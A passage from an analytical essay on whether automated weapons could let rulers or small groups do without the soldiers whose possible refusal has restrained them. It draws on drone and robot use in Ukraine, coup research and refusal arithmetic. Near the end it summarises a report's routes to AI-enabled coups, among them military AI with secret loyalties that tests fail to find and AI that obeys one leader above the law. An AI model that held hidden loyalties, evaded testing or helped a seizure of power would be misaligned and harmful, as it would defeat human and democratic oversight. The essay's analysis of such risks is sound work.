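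He is writing mainly about wars between states, but the distinction also applies to a ruler at home. A ruler who lives off an oil field may need only machines that keep people away from it, but one who lives off taxes has to get millions of people to work, trade and pay, and gains little by killing them. Smith makes a related comparison with Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, whose governments earn money from natural resources and put great effort into preventing revolt. He asks what such countries will look like when repression becomes cheaper. The danger therefore seems to vary with where a government's money comes from, and it would spread to other countries if machines replaced their workers too.

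Gartzke thinks that repression could become cheaper. Occupying a country takes a lot of labour, and he believes this cost helped to end European colonial rule because it was more efficient to leave the work to local dictators. Cheap ground robots could do the patrols and other routine tasks of an occupation, and machines that reduce the cost of controlling a foreign population would also reduce it at home. He adds that democracy has depended partly on how hard it is to coerce large populations and partly on the need for their labour, and automation could reduce both.

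This is close to the full argument for premise 3, but Gartzke calls it "highly speculative" and offers little evidence for the robots. His only example is Israel's use of remotely controlled systems to patrol its borders. Those systems still need human operators, and watching a border is much simpler than governing a town.

### Who pays for the war

Capital-intensive armies can weaken a restraint on leaders even while elections continue. Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that such armies make war more attractive to the median voter, the person in the middle of the income scale, whose support usually decides a majority vote. Few voters have to fight, and the rich pay most of the taxes that buy the weapons. In an interview with Holland for *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?* (2014), Caverley described such wars as "check-writing rather than social mobilization".

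An invented country has five voters with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 190. A war costs 30, paid for by a 10 percent income tax, and each voter values victory at 4. The country as a whole loses, because it spends 30 to gain 20. But the three poorest voters pay only 1, 2 and 3, so each of them gains, and they outvote the other two. If the war instead required equal service from everyone, a burden equivalent to 6 each, all five would vote against it. Greater inequality makes the problem worse, because the rich pay a larger share of the tax.

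Opinion polls show that wars can barely affect most voters' lives. In 2011, after a decade of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, half of the Americans in one poll said the wars had made very little difference to their lives. In 1957, 51 percent of French respondents called the Algerian war France's most important problem, but only 9 percent called it the most important problem for themselves and their families. France had increased its troops in Algeria by two and a half times since 1955 and its spending by nearly eight times.

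These figures fit Caverley's theory but don't show that voters want more war. In a symposium on the book, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), David Lake notes that the underlying theory, in which poorer voters use their majority to tax the rich, has found little support in other areas of policy. Elizabeth Saunders separates the book's claim that voters actively push leaders towards war from its claim that voters who bear little of the burden of war stop paying attention and let leaders do as they please. She finds the second claim more plausible, since most voters know little about foreign policy and take their views from politicians.

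Inattention is also more relevant to rule by a few. A president who needs no conscripts can start a war without first persuading their families. He still needs money and votes, so the power to restrain him has shifted from soldiers towards taxpayers. Caverley's theory is about countries that remain democracies, so it does not predict that a president with an expensive army will cancel the next election.

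### The precedent after 1945

If having fewer soldiers makes countries less democratic, the effect should be visible in the period since the Second World War. Nuclear weapons gave a handful of people the means to destroy whole countries, and aircraft, missiles and guidance systems then let armies deliver explosives from far away. Onorato and colleagues tested for a turning point in 1970, around the time cruise missiles were being developed, and found that armies were smaller afterwards, both in absolute size and as a share of the population. Countries that had cruise missiles also mobilised fewer people. They are more cautious about this result than about their result for railways, because countries already planning smaller armies may have been the ones that acquired the missiles.

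Democracy nevertheless survived in the United States, Britain and France, which all had nuclear weapons. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and kept holding elections. This is strong evidence against the simple view that citizens keep their votes only as long as the state needs them as soldiers.

A defender of premise 3 can reply that nuclear weapons cannot police a street. A president who threatened to use one on his own capital city would be threatening his tax base, his supporters and probably himself. As Gartzke puts it, bombers and submarines are "pretty poor at crowd control". After 1945 capital replaced a great deal of labour in deterrence, but policing still took many people. The precedent is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if machines could replace the police as well.

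Wars against insurgents support this reply. Caverley cites research by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, who found that mechanised armies do worse in such wars because they harm bystanders, gather less intelligence and cannot keep the population secure. Despite its spending in Algeria, France still needed people to pacify the countryside. Local recruits made up 90 percent of the units that did this work, while a mostly professional reserve moved in to fight. France had spared its middle class by relying on other people, and parts of the professional army later tried to overthrow the government. One exception is Somaliland, where Britain used aircraft to defeat a rebellion in 1920, though the protectorate it kept there drained the Colonial Office's budget.

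The reply is convincing, but by the same standard a drone's success against tanks is no evidence that drones endanger democracy. Unlike a bomber, a small drone can follow and kill one person in a crowd without destroying the street, which makes it a more usable threat against protesters than any nuclear weapon. But it still cannot search a house, question a witness or take anyone to prison.

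## How many people does an army with AI still need?

An army that fights with AI in 2026 still needs many people, though it can keep more of them away from the enemy. In Ukraine, drones cause most casualties and ground robots carry a growing share of supplies. But people control almost all of these machines, and both sides want larger drone forces. So Premise 3, that AI weapons and surveillance can replace the people rulers have needed, holds for some military jobs but not yet for whole armies.

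### What drones do in Ukraine

Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, and credited drones with 32,739 of them, about 70 percent. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports these figures and explains that units record each hit on video in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and an innovation agency checks the recordings. But units earn points for verified hits and can exchange them for more drones, so they have a reason to claim as many casualties as they can. A Latvian intelligence service estimated that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of the deaths and injuries in both armies, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*.

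Two other common percentages measure different things. Drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Ukrainian defence ministry says drones account for about 90 percent of the Russian targets its forces hit, but a target can be a truck, a radar or another drone.

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and has bought many more since. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports $7.5 billion of drone contracts in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Successful strikes rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. But Russian casualties from drones fell over the same months, from almost 30,000 to 27,072, according to monthly figures in Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026).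 The additional strikes must have hit mostly equipment. Doubling successful strikes therefore does not double an army's power over people, especially once they have learned to hide.

### The people behind one flight

An attack with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching its video, typically takes three to six people. CSIS lists a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Other people deliver batteries, repair drones and train new pilots.

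Most drone attacks have failed when a pilot had to steer all the way to the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) put the usual success rate at 10 to 20 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous navigation. If each flight needs a crew of four, 100 hits take about 667 flights at a 15 percent success rate and about 133 at 75 percent. Counting each person on each flight as one crew assignment, that is a drop from about 2,667 assignments to 533. The software would therefore cut the labour per hit by four-fifths, even though the crew needed for each flight would stay the same.

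The success rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and the manufacturers have software to sell. The study reports that success becomes three to four times more likely, although its ranges imply an increase of anywhere from 3.5 to 8 times. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, claims in Interfax-Ukraine's *USF units destroy over 100,000 Russian servicemen in year* (2026) that it carried out 1.65 million missions and hit 350,000 targets in about a year, or one target for every 4.7 missions. This figure is cruder and is not a hit rate, since some of those missions were presumably reconnaissance.

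Brovdi's branch makes up 2.5 percent of the Ukrainian military, and he wants to double its share, according to *Russia’s losses have exceeded its mobilization numbers for fifth consecutive month* (2026), on the news site Censor.NET. In April 2026 the branch inflicted 31 percent of the casualties that Ukrainian drones caused. Drone crews elsewhere in the armed forces inflicted the rest, so the share of the military doing this work is higher than 2.5 percent.

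Russia plans to almost double the number of people in its drone force during 2026, if estimates from Ukraine, its enemy, are roughly right. Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, estimated that Russia's force had 86,000 people at the start of the year and 114,000 by May, with a target of 168,000 by the end of the year (Kyiv Independent, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, 2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief gave similar numbers in April, with 101,000 people and a target of 165,500 (Terajima, *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500*, 2026).

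An army with a growing drone force could still need fewer people overall if the rest of it shrank faster. But Russia continues to recruit about 30,000 contract soldiers a month, according to the Finnish news report *Robotit eivät vuoda verta* (Verkkouutiset, 2026). Brovdi claims that Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 156,735 Russian soldiers between December and April, more than the 148,400 Russia recruited in that time. If so, Ukraine's drones have increased Russia's need for soldiers.

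### Which steps the machines perform

AI now helps drones most in the last part of a flight. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes in detail one example, Russia's cheap Molniya drone. An operator chooses a target and locks the drone onto it. Software then follows the moving shape in the camera picture and corrects the drone's course, even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. The software does not identify the shape as a tank or a bus, so a person still has to choose the target and can refuse to do so until the moment of locking on.

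More advanced software can pick out vehicles, artillery and people in an image. CSIS's 2025 study found that the software's average range in combat had grown from 300 metres to 1 kilometre, with 2 kilometres possible in good conditions. In 2024 the Ukrainian army bought only 10,000 drones with AI out of nearly 2 million built that year. By 2026 CSIS described target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine, and every mass-produced Russian Molniya drone had some basic AI.

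According to the 2025 study, operators can learn to use drones with these functions in 30 minutes to a day. This short training time may matter as much for premise 2 as any cut in crew size. If soldiers gain leverage by being hard to replace, as the history of rowers and knights suggests, a pilot whose replacement can be trained within a day has much less leverage over his commander than one whose job takes years to learn, even though the army still needs someone to do the job.

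Ground robots are harder to operate than aerial drones because the terrain is full of obstacles. A Ukrainian official quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) called it a misconception that any drone pilot could immediately operate one. Ukrainian officials also insisted that soldiers would keep control of lethal decisions. Civilians still live near the front, and Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, thinks it would be very dangerous to let robots decide whom to kill there.

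Russia may already have gone further. Bondar concludes that it has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run AI, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. V2Us have selected targets in flight and used painted markings to coordinate with each other. If this analysis is correct, the V2U has no human operator after launch who could decide against the strike.

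Experts disagree about what counts as full autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, of which Bondar is also an author, says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", yet it also says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026 by flying at propane tanks at a petrol station. The New York Times had reported that the drone was fully autonomous. Sparrow doubts this, because people had chosen gas tanks as its target, picked the petrol station and launched the drone towards it. He adds that older weapons, such as Israel's Harpy, which searches for radars by itself, already had comparable abilities.

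The number of people the drone replaces matters more for premise 3. A V2U needs no pilot, so it might reduce a crew of four to three, or to two if nobody has to watch its sensors. Someone still has to prepare it, carry it forward and launch it.

Manufacturers' claims need particular caution. ZALA Aero, the Russian company that makes the Lancet attack drone, says a Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and a Lancet operator has said that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of the strike told Bondar that the Lancet's flight path looked more like a person was flying it. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has advertised drone swarms since 2021 in which one operator would set the goals and software would divide up the tasks. Bondar found no evidence that the swarms reached the battlefield, and by August 2025 industry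 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

### Assaults without infantry

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade carried out what it called the war's first documented machine-only ground assault, north of Kharkiv, though Reuters could not verify that it was the first. People remotely controlled dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that attacked Russian positions, some firing machine guns and others laying or clearing mines. Reuters' *Ukrainian brigade pioneers remote-controlled ground assaults* (2025) reports that ground-robot crews usually stay at least 2 kilometres back and that infantry advanced after the robots had finished.

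In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) treated this as a new milestone, but a Ukrainian commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said the operation had taken place in the summer of 2025. Defense One (2026) compared Zelensky's account with a fuller one that Zinkevych's brigade had published in July 2025. According to the brigade, aerial drones and robots carrying explosives attacked the Russian fortifications. The surviving soldiers surrendered as another robot approached a destroyed dugout, and drones guided them to the Ukrainian lines.

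Zinkevych told CNN that his unit took the position "without a single shot being fired", which seems inconsistent with a destroyed dugout unless he meant only gunfire. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that a pilot controlled the machines from miles away, and that Zinkevych's claim of a historic first is hard to corroborate. The drones could escort prisoners because they had already chosen surrender over death. A crowd in its own city would be much harder to march anywhere, because people could run down side streets or to friends' houses.

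The same army corps says that a single robot with a machine gun held an intersection for 45 days in 2025. Its operator sat about 10 kilometres away, and other drones watched the area and alerted him to Russian movements. The robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026). So no soldiers were at the intersection between those visits, but the operation still needed an operator, drone crews and mechanics. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry.

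Robot assaults have since become more common. A source in Zinkevych's company told AFP in April 2026 that the company had carried out more than 100 attacks with ground robots. Some larger operations still use robots to prepare the way for people. In Operation Vivaldi in the Donbas, robots penetrated the Russian lines and cleared a path for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026). In November, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots towards Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026).

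Fighting is a small part of what Ukraine's ground robots do. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks involve supplies or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. In another regiment, robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries. Across the front, Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 100,000 missions between 1 January and 20 August 2026. Bidochko argues that the robots mainly "absorb" labour and do little to make the army more lethal.

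The use of robots to carry loads to the front is the clearest case in the war of machines replacing people, because the same work continues with fewer carriers. Soldiers who carry ammunition have unusual leverage because they can stop an army by refusing to move, and Ukraine now depends on fewer of them over the last few kilometres. It depends more on the people who operate and repair the robots, though one operator working under cover may be easier to supervise than a column of porters.

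Ukraine also uses robots to spare its soldiers' lives. Six robots were lost trying to reach a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and a seventh brought him out. Washington Technology puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so the seven would have cost between $70,000 and $210,000. A government that puts a high value on its soldiers' lives will consider that a low price for saving one.

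### AI in headquarters

Software has also taken over work in headquarters, where claims of saved labour are harder to check. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, sound sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots, and tracks whose drone is where. CSIS thinks Ukraine could not manage its roughly 400 types of drones without such software. But an army without Delta would have flown fewer drones, or lost more of them to confusion, rather than employed thousands of extra clerks to do the same job.

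The US military uses the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that gives its users a common picture of the enemy. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made it a formal, permanent programme. Other systems and people still do much of the planning, because Maven was not designed to plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones. The army, navy and air force are also developing their own command systems, so even if software reduces the staff needed in one place, the military may need more engineers elsewhere.

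Russia mostly adapts other countries' language models. Bondar reports that its developers build government and military applications on the Western models Llama and Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. We can't tell from an army's use of these models how many staff officers they have replaced.

The most precise claim about saved labour concerns Griselda, a Ukrainian system that transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian messages. CSIS's 2025 study lists as a main finding that AI replaces 99 percent of human labour in this kind of work. The Decoder, summarising the same study, attributes the figure to Griselda's founder, who has an interest in promoting it. Even if he is right, the figure applies only to transcription and analysis. One analyst might now do work that would have taken 100, but an intelligence office might previously have employed only ten and left most of the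 messages unread. That office would save nine jobs and read many more messages.

Even a very expensive air force still uses a lot of labour. On 2 April 2026, a US F-15E was shot down over Iran, and the operation to recover its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. CSIS cites this as an argument for robots, since nobody has to rescue a drone. Drones do save this labour, but by removing the crew rather than by making better decisions.

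Some officers say machines have shortened the chain of command. According to Bidochko, ground robots in the 3rd Army Corps give battle captains a shared live picture, so they can coordinate units directly instead of waiting for approval through the hierarchy. This could make a coup easier, because fewer people handle each order and so could block it, but it could also make one harder, because junior officers have more freedom to decide how to carry orders out. An army organised like this may fight faster but be harder for one person in the capital to direct. Brovdi thinks Russia cannot command its drone force remotely and centrally.

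### Money and deliveries

Governments are spending heavily on machines that would need fewer people, but budgets and targets are poor evidence that those machines exist. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, with a budget of $225 million, replaced it in late 2025. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much, which it can't spend unless Congress approves it. CSIS considers buying drones easier than getting them to work together, because American services and manufacturers use incompatible control software. In May 2026 the army held a hackathon to help its systems exchange data.

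Russia wants to produce 130,000 large drones a year and expects to need 1 million drone specialists by 2030, according to Bondar. Many of those specialists would be civilians, so the figure is not a forecast of army size. But a government that expected autonomy to make operators unnecessary would have little reason to train so many. Volunteers working in garages, outside official programmes, developed the first version of Russia's most successful recent drone, the Molniya, for about $300 each. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of a later model, compared with 400 of the Lancet, which costs around $50,000.

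Both armies also depend on people abroad. More than half of the AI-related parts that specialists recovered from Russian drones came from American companies, while China supplied less than 9 percent. But Chinese firms make the motors and batteries for Russia's V2U drone, and China has banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine. In February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister persuaded Elon Musk to disable the Starlink internet terminals that Russian forces were using, which weakened their communications with drone crews. A foreign supplier was thus able to hamper the Russian army without any Russian soldier refusing an order.

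Ukraine's ground-robot programme has delivered more robots than most. Verkkouutiset reports that about 15,000 have gone to 167 units since the beginning of 2025, with another 25,000 planned for early 2026. Zinkevych hopes robots will replace up to 30 percent of personnel in the most dangerous areas during 2026, which would be a smaller share of the army as a whole.

### Why armies may still need mass

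In *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson (2025) argues from history that when two technologically equal sides fight for survival, they keep escalating until only large numbers of people can decide the war. He thinks Western governments have too much faith in machines, which will make wars easier to start and harder to finish. He also expects killing people to remain the aim, because human suffering has the greatest effect on political will.

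Ferguson lists several failed or doubtful forecasts. In 2017 a British intelligence analyst predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2014 an American general suggested that robots could replace a quarter of US troops by 2030, and the head of Britain's armed forces said something similar in 2020. These forecasts are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are weaker evidence about what machines can do, because they predate most of Ukraine's robots.

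His figures suggest that Western forces have already replaced some people with money. The basic US defence budget was about $480 billion for 1.5 million active-duty personnel in 2008, and the 2024 request was $895 billion for 1.28 million. Spending per person rose from $320,000 to almost $700,000, not adjusted for inflation. The British Army shrank from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950. Neither change was purely a choice of machines over people. The US military, for example, missed its 2023 recruiting goals by 41,000. Neither country has since fought an equal opponent, which would test whether its smaller force is as strong as the old one.

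Ukraine is short of people too. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes machines holding more and more of the front line. The shortage helps explain why Ukraine buys so many robots, since it makes each soldier more valuable. It also suggests that robots are not yet close substitutes for infantry. If they could do an infantryman's whole job, a country with 15,000 of them would feel the shortage much less.

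An essay from the Hoover Institution gives three reasons why people will remain necessary. Controlling a population requires people on the ground, machines lack the judgement of experienced soldiers, and victory depends on a nation's will to fight. The second reason looks weaker after the V2U, but the first is still strong. The essay also calls it puzzling that countries close to the front are considering some form of conscription just as unmanned weapons spread. The explanation may be that a country expecting a long war against Russia needs people to fly drones as well as hold trenches, and the Russian army is getting larger numbers of both.

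Ferguson's argument is more convincing about wars between great powers than about coups, which can be over in days. Europe could need conscripts to defend itself against Russia even if a much smaller force could overpower a European government.

### Substitution so far

None of these figures gives an elasticity of substitution, because in Ukraine the costs, the tactics and the enemy have all changed at once.

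The numbers do suggest a rough formula for drone attacks. Let $K$ be the number of drones available for a wave of attacks, $L$ the number of crew, $a$ the number of drones each person can handle, and $h$ the chance that a drone hits its target. The expected number of hits is

$$F = h \cdot \min(K, aL)$$

With four people per drone, $a$ is 0.25. To get 100 hits, an army needs 2,667 people if its success rate is 15 percent and 533 if it is 75 percent. If software also let each person handle five drones, the army with the 75 percent rate would need 27 people.

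The elasticity in this formula is still zero, but the number of people falls by 99 percent, which may be few enough for a ruler to choose them all himself. Terminal guidance has probably achieved the first part of this reduction. The second part depends on swarms, which were still small experiments in Ukraine in 2025. The nearest thing to a swarm that Russia is known to have used is a group of V2Us that follow each other's markings. Even with swarms, the 27 people could only destroy targets, and others would have to occupy the ministries and run the trains.

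## How could a small group seize a state with automated weapons?

A small group could seize a state by controlling a modest force near the capital and getting every other armed unit to stay out of the fight. Many coups have succeeded that way without any AI. Automated weapons that obey every order could serve as the group's force, but they would help much less in keeping the rest of the army in its barracks, as long as that army consists of people.

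### How coups work without AI

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by choosing what most of the others choose. Older accounts treated it as a small battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a violent election, which the more popular side wins. In Singh's account, a battalion commander who hears that tanks have surrounded the palace has to pick a side quickly, and he could be killed if he picks the wrong one. So he tries to guess what the other commanders will do, while they try to guess what he will do.

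Singh's evidence includes 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed, the historian Danny Orbach writes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). They chose the side that seemed more likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

Suppose a commander loses $a$ if he joins a coup that fails, and $b$ if he stays loyal and the coup succeeds. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability $p$, joining costs him $(1-p)a$ on average and staying loyal costs him $pb$. He joins if

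$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 9 and $b$ is 3 (invented figures), he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 75 percent chance of succeeding. His politics shift this threshold a little. It falls to 67 percent if he likes the plotters enough to value siding with them at 1, and rises to 83 percent if he dislikes them equally. A rumour that raises his estimate from 50 to 90 percent will make him join in either case.

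Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They seize a radio or television station and announce that the army is behind them, which Singh thinks works better than explaining why their cause is just. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described another method from the book in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander has reason to think the others support it.

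To show how a minority can win, Davidson imagines plotters with a tenth of the army who storm the main buildings and frighten key commanders into silence. Most of the other soldiers may prefer the old government, but asking one another would be dangerous, so each sees only that nobody is resisting.

### Generals do better than colonels

Singh counted 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238, about half, succeeded. He sorted the plotters into three groups: generals at the top, the majors and colonels who command fighting units in the middle, and captains and everyone below them at the bottom. The middle and bottom groups made 197 of the attempts. Attempts led by higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed.

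Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. They classified plotters by political position instead of rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led coups in Egypt in 1952 and 1954, but they count only the second as a coup by an insider because by then he belonged to the ruling junta. Insiders were much more likely to succeed. Their coups also tended to preserve authoritarian rule, while successful coups by outsiders sometimes opened the way to democracy.

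Generals do better at coups than colonels, even though colonels command the fighting units, which suggests that firepower does not decide the outcome. Generals have connections and influence, and can control what other officers hear. A technician whose only asset was a fleet of 10,000 drones would have more weapons than most colonels, but no general would treat a call from him as a sign of what the army intends to do.

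However, Capozza (2026) points out in *When Coups Win* that plotters choose when to act, so the success rate reflects how much risk they accept. It therefore doesn't directly measure how much rank helps. A general with a lot to lose might wait until his chances are 70 percent, while a desperate captain acts at 30 percent. Generals would then succeed more than twice as often, even if a general and a captain who acted at the same moment would have had equal chances. Similarly, if drones made coups easier, plotters might attempt more coups and still fail about half the time.

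The evidence on coups also comes mostly from countries unlike those that lead in AI. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts about 29 coups and attempts since 2010, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' Human Development Index. A country that has had a successful coup is more likely to have another attempt. Orbach adds that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and that a sample starting in 1950 leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan.

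### When soldiers would not obey

The eighth case is Moscow in August 1991, when a junta tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The junta had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old generals and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. This campaign of misinformation, as Orbach calls it, made the plotters almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they called off their attack on parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

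So the plotters gave up partly because they feared disobedience that had not happened. This supports premise 2, that people's power to refuse has restrained rulers, and suggests that the fear of refusal can be enough. If the plotters had commanded an obedient robot force, Yeltsin could have frightened them only by convincing them that the robots were broken or that somebody else controlled them.

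In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh's theory recommends. But President Erdogan was still alive and spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone. All the major opposition parties condemned the coup, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Singh had concluded that street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup, and Orbach thinks the Turkish case is a reason to re-examine that conclusion. However, a crowd can't trap a drone flying overhead the way it can trap a tank whose crew is unwilling to drive over people. Erdogan's broadcast could have worked just as well against a coup with drones, because human commanders elsewhere were the ones who needed to know he was alive.

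Soldiers' ideas about who has the right to rule can decide which side they expect to win. In February 1936, Japanese lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, assassinated political and military leaders and occupied much of the area. Some senior officers sympathised, and others began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Officers regarded his authority as divine, so hardly anyone could still expect the rebels to win, and the rebel soldiers deserted. Orbach uses this case against Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter, but the two views are compatible, because an officer who only wants to be on the winning side still has to consider what the others believe.

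Shared beliefs can also protect a dictator, because soldiers' refusal to obey limits anyone who needs soldiers, including people trying to remove him. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 assumed that their soldiers would not follow them while he was alive. When Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even some of the plot's supporters began to desert. Germany would have benefited if the conspirators had had an army of machines that obeyed them.

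Soldiers can bring down a ruler by refusing to obey him. The essay from the Institute for Advanced Study recounts that in 2001, army commanders in the Philippines said they would no longer follow President Joseph Estrada's orders, and he lost office without a formal military intervention. In the Arab Spring, mass uprisings removed rulers only where the army abandoned the ruler. The army's decision may not have caused the ruler's fall in every case, since soldiers also abandon rulers who already seem likely to fall. But a ruler with automated forces would at least not lose them because soldiers refused to obey.

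### The arithmetic of refusal

If a plot needs $n$ people, and each of them refuses with probability $q$ regardless of what the others do, the chance that nobody refuses is $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 1 percent, that chance is 90 percent for ten people, 37 percent for 100, and about 0.004 percent for a thousand. Under these assumptions, replacing a thousand soldiers with ten technicians makes a plot that was almost certain to fail likely to succeed.

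Yet a thousand soldiers did march into Tokyo in 1936, so the calculation must be incomplete. Plots seldom need every soldier. If 900 out of 1,000 are enough, ten or so refusals won't stop the plot.

The assumption of independence is a bigger mistake. In Singh's game, soldiers watch one another, so they tend to obey together or refuse together. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the soldiers expect the coup to win, in which case each refuses with a probability of only 0.01 percent. There is a 20 percent chance that they expect it to fail, and then each refuses with a probability of 5 percent. The average soldier still refuses about 1 percent of the time, but the results are very different:

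| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses, if refusals are independent | Chance if refusals depend on expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 72% |

When people decide whether to refuse based on who they expect to win, replacing 990 of the 1,000 raises the chance of complete obedience from 72 to 92 percent. The plotters could gain as much by appearing likely to win.

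Machines would make a much bigger difference where soldiers would surely expect a coup to fail. If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, a thousand people will almost never all obey, but ten will about 60 percent of the time. Plotters could improve those odds by choosing the ten themselves. So automation may matter least in countries with frequent coups, where soldiers readily join a likely winner, and most in established democracies. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same. Replacing them with machines would remove an unusually strong obstacle to a coup.

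### Four routes

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors: AI systems that are loyal only to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. It uses these factors to derive four ways to stage a coup with military AI.

| Route | Who could use it | What it requires |
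|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | A head of state or senior officer | Military AI that puts one person's orders above the law |
| Secret loyalties | Most likely the head of an AI company | Military AI with a hidden allegiance that tests fail to find |
| Hacking | Anyone with a very large lead in cyber capabilities | Autonomous weapons in wide use, preferably with the same weaknesses |
| Rapid private build-up | A company head, head of state or senior officer | AI that can design and make weapons with little human help |

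The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It says all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025, when the report was published. Its argument is therefore about obedient superhuman AI. The extent to which narrow AI would be enough varies by route.

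**A flawed chain of command** requires the least technical capability. Forethought expects heads of state to demand AI weapons that obey them, and in many countries they could cite their formal command of the military. In a crisis, a government might deploy such weapons before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order. In one of Forethought's scenarios, robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. Davidson thinks it might be legal under current US law to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

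Existing narrow AI weapons follow instructions and can't refuse an order. Human operators are responsible for keeping their use legal, so a president who wants to misuse them has to find operators who will go along. If swarm software and good terminal guidance cut the crews needed for a hundred hits to a few dozen people, the president could pick them all personally. They would be enough to kill a cabinet or block the roads into a capital.

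A chain of command that prevents a mutiny can also enable a self-coup. Robots that always obeyed the head of state over other commanders would have crushed the Tokyo rebels within hours of the emperor's order. They would also clear a parliament for a president who had lost an election. Designers who worry mainly about mutinous colonels may therefore build the weapons a leader would need for a self-coup.

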